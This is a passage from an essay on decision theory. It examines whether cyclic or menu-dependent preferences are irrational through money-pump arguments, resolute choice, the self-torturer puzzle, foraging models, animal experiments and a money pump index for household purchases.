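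Gustafsson admits that such restrictions depart from a purely formal approach to decision theory. The structure of the professor's preferences had seemed enough to show that they were irrational, but the money-pump argument also needs a claim about what it is rational to care about. Another money pump can't establish this claim, because we would have to decide which of its outcomes were the same before we could say that anyone had been exploited.

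### Leaving the description to the agent

Mamou thinks that moderate Humeans can avoid such claims. In his view, decision theory starts from a description of the problem that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice can describe his situation with three options or with four, but he can't say that both are complete. If he only cares about where he goes, the three-option description is complete and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, that description is incomplete. Mamou thinks that decision theory can't determine which description is right, so he proposes a separate theory of representation to do this.

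This gives transitivity some content, as long as Maurice can't invent his concerns afterwards. A professor who cares only about rank and money can't remove a cycle by bringing up the menu. But if we describe options by what people do care about, someone who sincerely cares about the menu for its own sake has no cycle, however strange her tastes. Mamou allows that an argument against Humeans might still succeed earlier, when we choose how to describe the options.

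He also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem, since the value of an option there doesn't depend on how finely we divide it. If C means that Maurice looks like a coward, the value of staying at home is an average over the two cases:

Des(H) = Des(H and C) · P(C | H) + Des(H and not C) · P(not C | H)

Suppose that staying at home is worth 10 to him if he doesn't look like a coward and 0 if he does, while Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4. If the probability that he would look like a coward is p, staying at home is worth 10(1 − p). Before he knows the alternative, p might be ½, and home would be worth 5, which is less than Rome but more than mountaineering. If he learns that the alternative is Rome, p falls to 0 and home is worth 10. If he learns that it is mountaineering, p rises to 1 and home is worth 0. His preferences are never cyclic at any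 one time, because learning the alternative changes how much he expects staying at home to be worth. But this explanation assumes that he cares about looking like a coward. Mamou concludes that we still have to decide which features to include when we use Jeffrey's theory.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

If the menu is part of an outcome, some pairs of outcomes can never be offered as a choice. Maurice ranks Hᵣ above M, but no one can offer him a choice between them, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome wouldn't be the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson calls preferences non-practical if they include a comparison between such a pair.

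Someone with a real cycle could avoid being pumped if one of the preferences in it is non-practical. Suppose a keener climber agrees with Maurice that Hᵣ ≻ R and R ≻ M, but prefers M to Hᵣ. His preferences are cyclic even though his descriptions of the options already include the menu. To use the upfront pump on him, a dealer would have to let him swap Hᵣ for M at the last offer, which is impossible. Gustafsson's argument requires that the sequence of offers could occur, so it doesn't seem to apply to him.

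Gustafsson answers with his principle of individuation. The climber may rationally care about whether he is a coward, but not about which alternatives he had. He must therefore be indifferent between staying at home when the only alternative is Rome and staying at home without being a coward, so these count as the same outcome. Philip Pettit had made a related point about desire in general, that people are moved by an option's properties and not by the option itself. For example, someone may want to go to the cinema because of the film and also want not to go because going would disappoint his mother.

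The climber can choose to stay at home instead of mountaineering without being a coward if, for example, he has just returned from a much harder climb. Suppose the travel agent tells him in advance that he will get three offers. He can first pay $20 to stay at home. If he refuses, he can go to Rome for free, and if he refuses that too, he can go mountaineering for free. If he refuses all three, he stays at home for free. He would accept mountaineering at the last offer, so he would choose Rome at the second. At the first offer he therefore pays $20 to stay at home, which he could have done for free.

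This scheme wouldn't work on Maurice. After a hard climb, he would prefer staying at home to either trip, so he would refuse all three offers. Without that excuse, he would choose mountaineering at the last offer to avoid looking like a coward, so he would choose Rome at the second. At the first, he might pay $20 to stay at home if ending the conversation that way didn't look cowardly. But he wouldn't have paid for something he could have kept for free, because refusing every offer would have left him at home looking like a coward.

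Gustafsson's reply works only if we can separate what the person cares about from the menu. This is harder for someone who values fasting, because he can fast only if there is food he could eat. No dealer could offer him a fast on a menu without food, so a money pump that needed such an offer would be impossible. It is also hard to see why it would be irrational for him to care whether food is available.

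James Dreier also used non-practical preferences to test whether a finer description is legitimate. We can ask Maurice whether he would prefer Hᵣ to M if he could somehow choose between them. If he would, he cares about how staying at home relates to the particular alternative, and his original preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care about the alternatives, his preferences are irrational.

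Mamou objects that some people would fail the test unfairly. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because she gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer Hᵣ to M, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

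The test seems easy to adjust for Mauricette. She divides Rome, rather than home, into two options. Rome when the alternative is mountaineering ranks first, followed by mountaineering, then home, and then Rome when the alternative is home. We should therefore ask whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou worries that people would have to check every comparison of this kind before they could count as rational, but Mauricette only needs to answer questions about the option she wants to divide.

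### Does the cake change when the plate does?

Sen's guest, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, violates contraction consistency only if the medium slice is the same option whether or not there is a larger one. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that Sen's examples leave out features that are crucial to the choice. The inconsistency disappears if we include them, for example by describing a slice as both medium-sized and second-largest. This description doesn't introduce any norms about greed or politeness, because which slice is second-largest is a fact about the plate, and the guest needs to know it to apply her rule.

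The reply is especially convincing when the omitted feature concerns somebody else. In an example that Mamou attributes to Sen, a guest picks one of two desserts and leaves the other for her friend. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness she takes the small apple over the big one. The cycle disappears if the description of each option includes what her friend gets. Leaving this out would be strange, because she obviously cares about it.

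Sen's objection to redescriptions that change with the menu applies most clearly to the extreme version of this method, which includes the whole menu in each option's description. No two menus then share an option, so contraction consistency never applies.

But we don't have to go that far in the cake example. We can describe each slice only by its size and its rank, counting from the largest. If the plate holds a medium slice and a large one, adding a tiny slice doesn't change the description of either. So if the guest takes the medium slice when the tiny one is there, contraction consistency still requires her to take it when the tiny one is gone. It no longer constrains her choice when the large slice is removed. This fits Neumann's remark that the resulting notion of consistency is clearer and more resilient but less aggressive.

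A defender of Sen could also say that Neumann's method supports Sen's main claim, that we need to know something about a person's aims before we can tell whether her choices are consistent. We include the rank of the slices in the description only because we know that the guest chooses by rank. If she had chosen by the amount of icing, we would have included that instead.

### Someone who enjoys the trip

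The description of an outcome can also include what happened earlier. Suppose a woman pays to swap A for B, then B for C, and then C for A. If these are stamps, she seems to have wasted her money. But if they are towns, she may have paid three train fares for a holiday she enjoyed. She prefers visiting A, B, C and A again, with the fares paid, to staying in A and keeping her money. Her preferences are about whole histories, and they needn't contain a cycle even if she takes the same trip every year.

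Someone who saw only the payments couldn't tell her apart from the victim of a money pump. To tell them apart, we need to know whether she prefers the whole sequence to staying where she was. The professor doesn't, since she would rather have contract A than have contract A and be $60 poorer.

A person whose preferences depend on the date may also pay repeatedly without being exploited. Suppose a man likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap them every Saturday and Monday. He gets the shirt he wants each time. But now suppose that, for next Monday, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He has a voucher for a red shirt. A dealer exchanges it for a yellow voucher, then for a green one, and then charges him a dollar for a red one. On Monday he wears the red shirt he would have worn anyway, but he has a dollar less. If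 he foresees the trades, the dealer can use the upfront pump instead.

The dealer can exploit him because he cares about his shirt and his money, but not about which vouchers he used to hold. If he cared about every detail of the past, having a red voucher after three trades would be a different outcome from having kept the original one. Gustafsson notes that fine-grained outcomes in general can belong to only one decision tree. An outcome that includes the whole series of offers can also belong to only one branch of that tree. The dealer could then never offer him the same outcome twice, and we could never tell from his behaviour that his preferences were cyclic, because we could always give a utility of 1 to the history that resulted and 0 to all the others.

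To avoid this, we have to ignore some differences between histories. We might ignore only those that the person doesn't care about, or also those that he can't rationally care about. Both rules give the same result for the man with the vouchers, but they may give different results for an agent who enjoys nothing about A, B and C except paying to go round them. If we ignore only the differences she doesn't care about, she has an unusual taste but no cycle in her preferences. To find a cycle, Gustafsson would have to argue that her taste is irrational, as he does for people who care about having kept to a plan.

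## Are the options single trades or whole plans?

Suppose the professor has turned down the first two offers in the upfront pump. She still holds contract A, and the dean offers to swap it for C. She can leave with A or C, and she prefers C. When the meeting began, though, four outcomes were possible: A − $20, B, C, or A for free. Does she have two options at the third offer, or four?

The answer affects what she should do at the start. If she has two options at the third offer, she takes C, and reasoning backwards from there leads her to pay $20 for A. If she treats the whole meeting as one choice among four outcomes, she won't pay, because she could have A, which is better than A − $20. She can plan to refuse every offer, and then turn down C at the third as planned.

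Separability, which Gustafsson assumes, limits her to A and C. It only stops her from basing her choice on branches of the decision tree that she can no longer reach, so the past can still matter in ordinary ways. For example, someone who has eaten two desserts may refuse a third because it would make her ill.

The economist Mark Machina described a case that seems to break this principle. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. She tosses, and Abigail wins. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother would face the same choice as before and want to toss again, yet it seems perfectly rational for her to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a toss is a different outcome from Abigail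 getting it because her mother picked her. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help the professor, who cares about her rank and salary and not about how she got them.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps work only on people who decide about each offer separately, whether or not they predict their later decisions. Someone who made a single choice among all four outcomes would never pick A − $20. He concludes that the pump gives you a reason to avoid cyclic preferences only if you will make your decisions one at a time. Most people will decide that way, because whole plans are hard to compare and nobody has complete control over what she does later.

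### Planning without predicting

If the professor does choose among all four outcomes, she needs a rule, since she prefers something else to each of them. The uncovered-choice rule excludes an outcome if there is another that she prefers both to it and to everything she prefers it to. It gives these results:

| Outcome | She prefers it to | She prefers these to it | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
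| A | B, A − $20 | C | Yes |
| B | C | A, A − $20 | Yes |
| C | A, A − $20 | B | Yes |
| A − $20 | B | A, C | No |

The rule excludes A − $20 because she prefers it only to B, and she prefers A to both. It doesn't exclude A, because she prefers only C to A, and she doesn't prefer C to B.

Other rules for cyclic preferences are less helpful. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed one in 1972, which Thoma (2024) discusses in *Preferences*. It lets a person choose any member of the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it. Since the professor prefers A to A − $20, A − $20 to B, B to C, and C to A, that group contains all four outcomes. Schwartz's rule would therefore let her pay the $20 even if she chose among whole plans.

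Suppose she follows the uncovered-choice rule but doesn't ask whether she will carry out her plan. Gustafsson calls this naive choice. In the upfront pump, it leads her to refuse to pay the $20. If her plan was to keep A, she abandons that plan at the third offer and leaves with C.

In the original sequence, though, the dean can plan to stop at B and still end up paying to get A back. At the start, the rule excludes A − $20 because A is available. By the last offer, the rule allows A − $20, but only because she has given A up.

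The rule also allowed her to plan to keep A and refuse the first swap, so the dean can't rely on getting her money. She could protect herself by choosing as she would from the original menu even after it shrinks, or by predicting how it will shrink and avoiding steps that might end badly.

### Keeping to a plan

Under McClennen's resolute choice, the professor keeps choosing from the original menu, so she sticks to her plan and refuses C. Rabinowicz reads McClennen as saying that the plan is a reasonable compromise between her earlier and later selves, from which all of them can benefit. Because of the plan, she gets A for free instead of paying $20 for it, which she prefers at both the first offer and the third.

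Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies by the third offer. If she breaks her plan then, she gets C instead of A − $20, and she prefers C to A. Her ranking already covers everything she cares about, so refusing C would go against her overall preference, which he thinks is irrational.

This is a serious objection, but people with cyclic preferences can't always avoid acting against a preference. As Thoma points out, someone who chooses from A, B and C all at once will prefer another option to whichever she takes. If that can be rational, we need a further reason to think that refusing C can't be. Gustafsson could say that the professor now has only two options and clearly prefers one of them. But a defender of resolute choice denies that those two options are all that matters, so this reply assumes separability.

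Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, agrees that resolute choice would protect someone with cyclic preferences, and he thinks some such preferences are reasonable. But he considers the inability to choose resolutely a misfortune, not a fault, so in his view a dealer could ruin someone who had done nothing wrong.

Some versions of resolute choice don't ask the professor to act against her preferences. In one version, she can't depart from a plan once she has adopted it. Gustafsson objects that people who make plans can usually still break them. If she has some way to bind herself, the decision tree should include it as another option, and it may cost money. Suppose a lawyer can draw up a binding promise. If the lawyer charges $30, she would rather pay the dean his $20. If the lawyer charges $5, she should hire him, but then she is paying $5 to stop her own preferences from leading her to trade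 away contract A, which a colleague who ranked the contracts A, B, C wouldn't need to do.

In another version, she has a second-order preference to be the sort of person who sticks to plans. Gustafsson replies that if this preference affects what she chooses, it belongs in her overall preferences, along with rank and salary. That seems correct. At the third offer she would then be comparing having A and keeping her plan with having C and breaking it, and she might prefer the first.

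Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for the professor to care about her plan for its own sake. She made it to avoid paying the dean, and at the third offer the dean is no longer asking for money. In Gustafsson's view, merely having decided earlier to refuse C gives her no reason to refuse it now. This is his least convincing objection to resolute choice, because it depends on what people may rationally value. Someone who likes to finish every book she starts may be a little rigid, but it's hard to see why she must be irrational, and the same goes for someone who likes to finish her plans. But Gustafsson's argument doesn't need this objection. Conceding the point would excuse people who value constancy, whose complete preferences may contain no cycle, but it wouldn't help the professor, who only wants rank and money.

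Schick thought the professor's earlier trades could matter for a different reason. The value of several trades together needn't be the sum of their separate values. The professor would pay $20 for any one of the dean's three swaps, but she wouldn't pay $60 for all three, because together they return her to the contract she started with. So when the dean offers the last swap, she may value it less because she has already made the other two.

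Schick is right that values don't always add up. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has just bought the right one, because she still has the right shoe and can wear the two together. But all that remains of the professor's earlier swaps is the fees, which she has paid whether or not she accepts the last offer. Those swaps lower the value of the last one only if she cares about the lost chance of keeping A, which Gustafsson regards as a sunk cost.

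A more modest policy is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to break it. This doesn't help the professor, because at the third offer she prefers to break it. It could help the person who can't compare an apple with an orange. Suppose she swaps her apple for an orange, and the dealer then offers to return the apple for the orange and a penny. She has no preference between the orange and the apple minus a penny, so she might accept and end up with her original apple and a penny less. If she had planned to keep the orange, she would refuse under this policy. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires the policy, since he sees nothing irrational in breaking a plan that one doesn't prefer to keep. But the person could still adopt it, and it would never require her to act against her preferences.

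### Avoiding steps that might end badly

Ahmed's rule of self-regulation, which left the professor with B instead of A − $20 in the upfront pump, takes the other approach. Under this rule, she doesn't resolve to do anything, but avoids steps that might lead to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from the plans still open to her. She can accept separability because she ignores plans that are no longer available.

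Gustafsson's lottery-ticket pump aims to catch her anyway. She can pay $20 now to keep whichever contract she draws, or wait and pay $40 after the draw for one she prefers:

| Contract drawn | If she pays $20 now | If she refuses and swaps later |
|---|---|---|
| A | A − $20 | C − $40 |
| B | B − $20 | A − $40 |
| C | C − $20 | B − $40 |

Gustafsson concludes that she should pay the $20, since both columns give her the same chances of the three contracts and refusing costs $20 more. Self-regulation can't stop her, because she would have picked the free ticket over either column.

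If we read the table one row at a time, however, refusing looks better whichever contract she draws, because she prefers C − $40 to A − $20, A − $40 to B − $20, and B − $40 to C − $20. A defender of self-regulation could use this to resist the pump. The professor would refuse to pay the $20 and later pay $40, but the $40 would get her a contract she prefers to the one she drew, so it's less obvious that the dean has exploited her.

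Gustafsson takes the conflict as further evidence that the professor's preferences are irrational. Comparing the chances and comparing the results of each draw favour different gambles. Both methods are hard to give up, and they can't conflict in this way for someone whose ranking of the contracts and charges has no cycle. So the table is a problem for the professor even if she finds a way to avoid losing money to the dean.

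### A thousand small improvements

A series of choices can go wrong even when nobody is exploiting the person making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns well, but the series does not. The best-known example is the self-torturer, whom the philosopher Warren Quinn introduced in 1990.

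The self-torturer agrees to wear a device that runs an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may advance it by one setting and get $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can also try out other settings each week, so he knows how the high ones feel. At every setting below 1,000, he prefers the next one, since it feels the same and he would be $10,000 richer. But at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device turned off, so his preferences form a cycle of all 1,001 settings.

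It is fairly clear that he should advance the dial for a while and stop before the pain gets too bad. As White (2015) explains in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, the difficulty is to say why going to 1,000 is irrational when he prefers every step, and why he may stop at a setting when he prefers the next one. We can't just say that he is wrong to want the next setting, because if someone offered him a single choice between settings 300 and 301, with no more offers to follow, it would seem reasonable to take 301 and the extra money.

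Quinn's solution was that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman added that he shouldn't abandon a plan if he can foresee regretting that. White objects that these solutions only explain what is wrong with someone who has made a plan. A man who makes none, and simply assumes he will stop in time, breaks no plan if he continues to 1,000. His only mistake can't be that he didn't plan, because another man without a plan might happen to stop at a sensible point. White therefore thinks we should judge the self-torturer by the plans it would have been reasonable to make, whether or not he made them.

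Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think that the self-torturer goes wrong without making any particular wrong choice. As White reports their view, his goal of a life relatively free of pain is vague, and no single advance of the dial is enough to defeat it. Similarly, someone can fail to write a book by never working on it, although no particular afternoon of work was essential. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that he is sometimes permitted to stop, because people couldn't pursue vague goals if they always had to take the best immediate option.

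This contradicts a principle Gustafsson defends, that if a series of choices is irrational but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. He argues that people choose at particular moments, so if nothing is wrong at any moment, the requirement on the whole series can't guide them away from completing it. But the requirement can offer some guidance. The would-be author knows that she has to work on some afternoons, and she can act on this without believing that she must start today.

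### Judging the whole series

In *Choosing Well* (2023), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that people judge options to be good, okay or terrible as well as comparing them with each other. The self-torturer may prefer every setting to the one before it and still think that some settings are good and others are terrible. In Thoma's account of the book, Andreou holds that, unless something unexpected happens, a series of choices shouldn't leave him in a lower category than he could have reached. The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single step clearly takes him from one to the next. Her rule therefore has to apply to the whole series, and it may require him to turn down a step he prefers.

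Thoma agrees that we should assess the whole series, but she doubts that this requires categories. The agent can do so using only his preferences if he applies the uncovered-choice rule to all the settings he could have reached.

Suppose, for example, that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 100 steps apart, and otherwise prefers the lower. (A real person's threshold would be less exact and would probably change as the pain got worse.) The rule excludes setting 199, because he prefers 0 both to 199 and to every setting he prefers 199 to, namely 100 to 198 and 299 to 1,000. It excludes each higher setting for the same reason, with the setting 199 steps below it in place of 0. It allows him to stop at any setting from 0 to 198, with as much as $1,980,000, but he must not advance to 199, even though he prefers it to 198.

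This gives him a sensible limit whether or not he has made a plan, but the rule also lets him stop at 0, so it doesn't explain why he should take any money. The rule excluded 199 because of setting 0, however, and by the time he reaches 198 he can't return to 0. If he applies the rule each week only to the settings still open to him, it always permits him to move on. After he passes 900, the remaining settings are all fewer than 100 steps apart, and the rule permits only 1,000. To stop at 198, he has to let settings he can no longer reach affect his choice, as the resolute professor does when she refuses C.

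Thoma also doubts that preferences should be treated as the final standard. People usually form a preference between complex options by weighing features such as pain and money, and they can make mistakes. Someone might prefer A − $20 to A by mistake, and it would be odd to conclude that she ought to pay the $20. If preferences can misrepresent what a person cares about, perhaps the self-torturer's do.

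Gustafsson thinks that the self-torturer's preferences are irrational, because they are cyclic and the money-pump argument applies to them. That argument assumes separability, so it won't convince someone who thinks the self-torturer should stop at 198 because of settings he has left behind. But there is a simpler reason to doubt his preferences. If each setting causes him harm that we can measure in money, and the harm at 1,000 comes to more than $10 million, then the average step does him more than $10,000 worth of harm, and he gets only $10,000 for it. At least one step must therefore harm him more than the money benefits him, even though he can't feel the difference. He has to either deny that the harm adds up in this way or give up his preferences and turn down $10,000 at some setting to avoid a difference he will never notice.

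## Can the best policy produce cyclic or menu-dependent choices?

The self-torturer gets into trouble by judging each advance of the dial separately. He could instead compare policies, where a policy is a rule for what to choose in every possible situation, and pick the one that produces the most of some single quantity. A ranking by a number can't contain a cycle. But choices made under the best policy can still look cyclic to an observer who records only which option someone took.

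Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection shapes behaviour, have worked out cases of this kind. They usually assume that an animal maximises its fitness (its expected reproductive success) or something that contributes to it, such as the rate at which the animal gains energy.

### A fallback for bad luck

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal can maximise fitness and still violate transitivity. This can happen because an option the animal doesn't take may affect what it can expect later, in particular by insuring it against a run of bad luck.

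An invented example shows how this can happen. A hungry bird needs one meal to survive the night, and it has time to look for food twice. There are three places it might look:

- A is an open field where it always finds food, but on each visit there is a 10% chance that a hawk kills it first.
- B is another open field, just as dangerous, where a bird that escapes the hawk finds food half the time.
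- C is a hedge, which is perfectly safe, but the bird finds food there on only 30% of its visits.

Only two of the places are open on a given day, and they stay open all day. Once the bird has eaten, it can hide until morning.

If A and B are open, the bird should go to A, which gives it a 90% chance of survival. Starting at B and keeping A in reserve would give it 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 85.5%.

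If B and C are open, it should start at B. A single visit to B succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so going to B and returning there if necessary succeeds with probability 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45), or about 65%. Trying C first and then B succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45, or 61.5%.

If A and C are open, it should start at C. It may find food there without any risk, and if it doesn't, it can still go to A. Its chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93%, compared with 90% if it goes straight to A.

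So the bird chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also violates contraction consistency. When all three places are open, it starts at C because it has A in reserve, but if A closes, it should start at B.

A bird with a fixed ranking of the three places would do worse. It would have to reverse at least one of these choices, and even the least harmful reversal, choosing A over C, would lower its chance of survival by three percentage points on days when those two places were open.

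### Food that may disappear

The bird's best choice depends on its state, since only a hungry bird has to keep looking. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour ‘irrational’ behaviour*, found that a forager maximising its long-term rate of energy gain can make cyclic choices without any such change of state. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result requires only that the options available now indicate which ones are likely to be available soon, and that the options don't all take the same time to handle.

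In one of their examples, there are three foods. Eating one doesn't use up the supply, but each food may disappear or return at any time step:

| Food | Energy | Steps to eat | Energy per step | Chance of disappearing, per step | Chance of returning, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.1% |

If every food stayed permanently, the forager should rank them by energy per step, which puts C first, then B, then A. If it could have only one meal before a long famine, it should rank them by total energy, which puts A first, then C, then B. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but the forager has reason to use the first ranking when B is present and the second when it isn't.

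Suppose A and B are present. B will probably remain available for hundreds of steps, so in the 20 steps it takes to eat A, the agent could eat B four times and get 32 units instead of 20. It should take B. Given B and C, it should take C, which provides 18 units in the time it takes to get 16 from two helpings of B.

When only A and C are present, the forager should take A. Both foods will almost certainly be gone by the end of the meal, and the forager will then wait more than 300 steps on average for another to appear. A provides two more units than C but takes ten more steps. The forager would probably have spent those steps waiting anyway, since there is only about a 3% chance that any food would return during them.

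The forager therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) reports this cycle from the paper. If all three foods are present, the forager should take C, because it can then eat two helpings of B and have 34 units by the time it would have finished A. Adding B to a menu of A and C thus changes its choice from A to C, even though it doesn't choose B.

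The same reasoning can apply to people. In an example from the University of Bristol, a property developer renovates one house at a time. She can't rule out a house just because she would choose another if those were the only two, since a third house might change how long she should be willing to spend on a renovation.

### Why the dealer makes no money

Suppose a dealer tries the upfront pump on the bird, which has a permit for field A. The bird can give up some energy, which slightly lowers its chance of survival, to keep the permit and end the meeting. If it refuses, it can exchange A for B. If it refuses that too, it can exchange A for C or keep A without giving up any energy.

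The bird's choice at the last offer depends on whether it can still go to A after taking C. If it can't, C gives it two visits to the hedge and a 51% chance of survival, so it keeps A. If it can, C gives it a 93% chance, so it accepts. Either way, it does better by waiting for the last offer than by taking B or paying to keep A. It pays nothing and has at least a 90% chance of survival.

The pump fails because "C" refers to two different prospects. The hedge with A in reserve gives the bird a 93% chance of survival, and the hedge with B in reserve gives it 61.5%. The bird chooses the first hedge over A, and B over the second hedge. An observer who records only "C" treats the two hedges as one outcome, as with Maurice's two ways of staying at home. The economist Herbert Gintis made this point about the 2014 model, telling Nature News that the choices only seem to violate transitivity, because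 there are more than three options.

The bird would be safe even if the details of this pump were different, because refusing every offer is one of the policies open to it. The best policy must therefore give it at least as good a chance of survival as refusing everything. If the bird knows what the dealer will do, it can't end up giving something up for what it could have kept anyway.

A dealer can still exploit the forager by changing its options unexpectedly. Suppose the forager has A. The dealer offers B, and the forager spends a little energy to swap A for B. The dealer then takes away A and offers C, and the forager spends more energy to swap B for C. Finally, the dealer takes away B and offers A again, and the forager spends energy to swap back to A. It has lost energy because it expected B to remain available, as B normally does. If B often disappeared like this, the forager's policy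 would no longer be the best one.

An experimenter can test whether this explanation accounts for a cycle by changing how long each food lasts. If B disappeared as quickly as A and C, the forager should take A over B, and the cycle would vanish. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who has observed slime moulds changing their choices when an option is added, suggested a similar test to Nature News. Animals would learn to forage for items with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing. She also thinks some apparently irrational behaviour may occur because experimenters offer several items at once to animals that evolved to encounter them one at a time.

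### Hungry starlings and confused worms

Animals have changed their choices in experiments when researchers added an option, but the cause may be hunger. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings to choose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both provided half a unit of food per second of waiting. Each bird also learned about a decoy, a third option that provided only a quarter of a unit per second. Separate treatments used two different decoys, one of which let the birds eat more over a whole session.

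For a group of six birds, the researchers did not correct this difference. These birds chose the smaller meal significantly more often when the richer decoy was available than when they chose between the two meals alone in the other treatment (p = 0.049). This seems to violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. But the birds had also eaten more in the treatment with the richer decoy. When the researchers compared choices with and without the decoy within a single treatment, where the birds had eaten equally well, they found no significant difference.

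A second group of six got extra food to even out the treatments, and the effect disappeared. Another experiment used no decoys and changed only how much the birds ate. The birds preferred the larger meal more strongly when they ate less (p < 0.008).

With six birds per group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect of the decoy itself. They separated the effect of hunger from that of comparing three options, but they didn't show that the birds' response to hunger was optimal. The larger meal provided more food in the long run in both treatments, yet the birds sometimes took the smaller one. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that such mistakes harm a well-fed bird less, so it can tolerate more of them. But well-fed birds also took longer to start pecking, and they may just have been paying less attention.

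The same paper reinterprets an experiment in which hummingbirds chose between artificial flowers holding 15 microlitres of 40% sucrose and 45 microlitres of 30% sucrose. Adding a third flower as a decoy, with 10 microlitres of 35% sucrose, strengthened their preference for the 45-microlitre flower. That flower provided energy fastest, at 92 joules per second, compared with 81.9 for the 15-microlitre flower and 59.5 for the decoy. Since the birds visited the decoy about a fifth of the time, they may have been getting less energy overall and so had more reason to choose the 45-microlitre flower. This is plausible, but nobody had controlled for the birds' energy intake, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they were hungry or misled by the decoy.

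Grey jays may also have been responding to hunger. One group made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while another group's options always had one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where the jays presumably felt less safe. The second group was more willing to go further in for three raisins, but it had collected only about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 for the first group.

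The nematode worm *C. elegans* provides better evidence of a processing limit. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm had a consistent ranking and only the majority preferences formed a cycle. They traced the cycle to how odours affect one another's processing within single sensory neurons.

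So the cause of the worms' cycle is unrelated to which foods will be available later. The neurons might still serve the worm well in the soil, where it may rarely meet this combination of odours at these doses. The researchers adjusted the doses until the cycle appeared, so the result is weak evidence of how often worms make inconsistent choices in nature.

Many other animals make consistent choices when offered two options at a time. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists studies of transitive choice in primates, birds, fish, bees and fruit flies, among others. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or in probability. But there is little reason to expect a cycle when options differ in only one respect.

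### How much could a dealer take from shoppers?

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimates how much money a dealer could extract from households whose food purchases were inconsistent. It uses data from the American Midwest between 1991 and 1993.

If a household buys one basket of food when it could have bought another for less, economists infer that it prefers the first. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a household buys two apples and four pears for $10. It could have bought four apples and two pears for $8. The next week the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears for $10, although the first week's basket would now cost only $8. The household therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other.

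A dealer who knew all this in advance, and could store or borrow fruit, could get each basket in the week when it cost $8 and sell it to the household in the week when it would pay $10. He would make $4 on purchases of $20, so the money pump index is 20%. In general, if a household buys baskets x₁, …, xₙ at prices p₁, …, pₙ, and each basket it buys costs at least as much as the next one in the cycle would have cost at the same prices, the index is

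Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where xₙ₊₁ is x₁ again. The top line is what the dealer could make, and the bottom line is what the household spends.

Echenique and colleagues found many violations, but the index was mostly small. They also used it in a statistical test that allows for errors in the data, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational. An earlier version of the paper, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), concluded that most households deviate from rationality but are close to it by this measure.

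But a household can score low just because prices hardly change. If the two fruits had cost $1 and $1.10 instead of $1 and $2, the same baskets would have given an index of only about 3%. So a small index means that a dealer couldn't have made much from these purchases at these prices, but the household's preferences may still be far from consistent.

A household's index is also hard to summarise when its purchases contain many cycles. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that calculating the mean or median across all the cycles is computationally hard, which makes these measures impractical for large sets of supermarket data.

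A household can have a large index without having made a mistake. It may have bought apples in the second week because it still had pears from the first. It would then have had good reason to pay $10 for a basket it had turned down at $8, just as a starling's best choice can depend on how much it has already eaten. The dealer could still have made his $4, but only if he knew in advance what fruit the household would have left.

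## Do language models have cyclic preferences, or only noisy ones?

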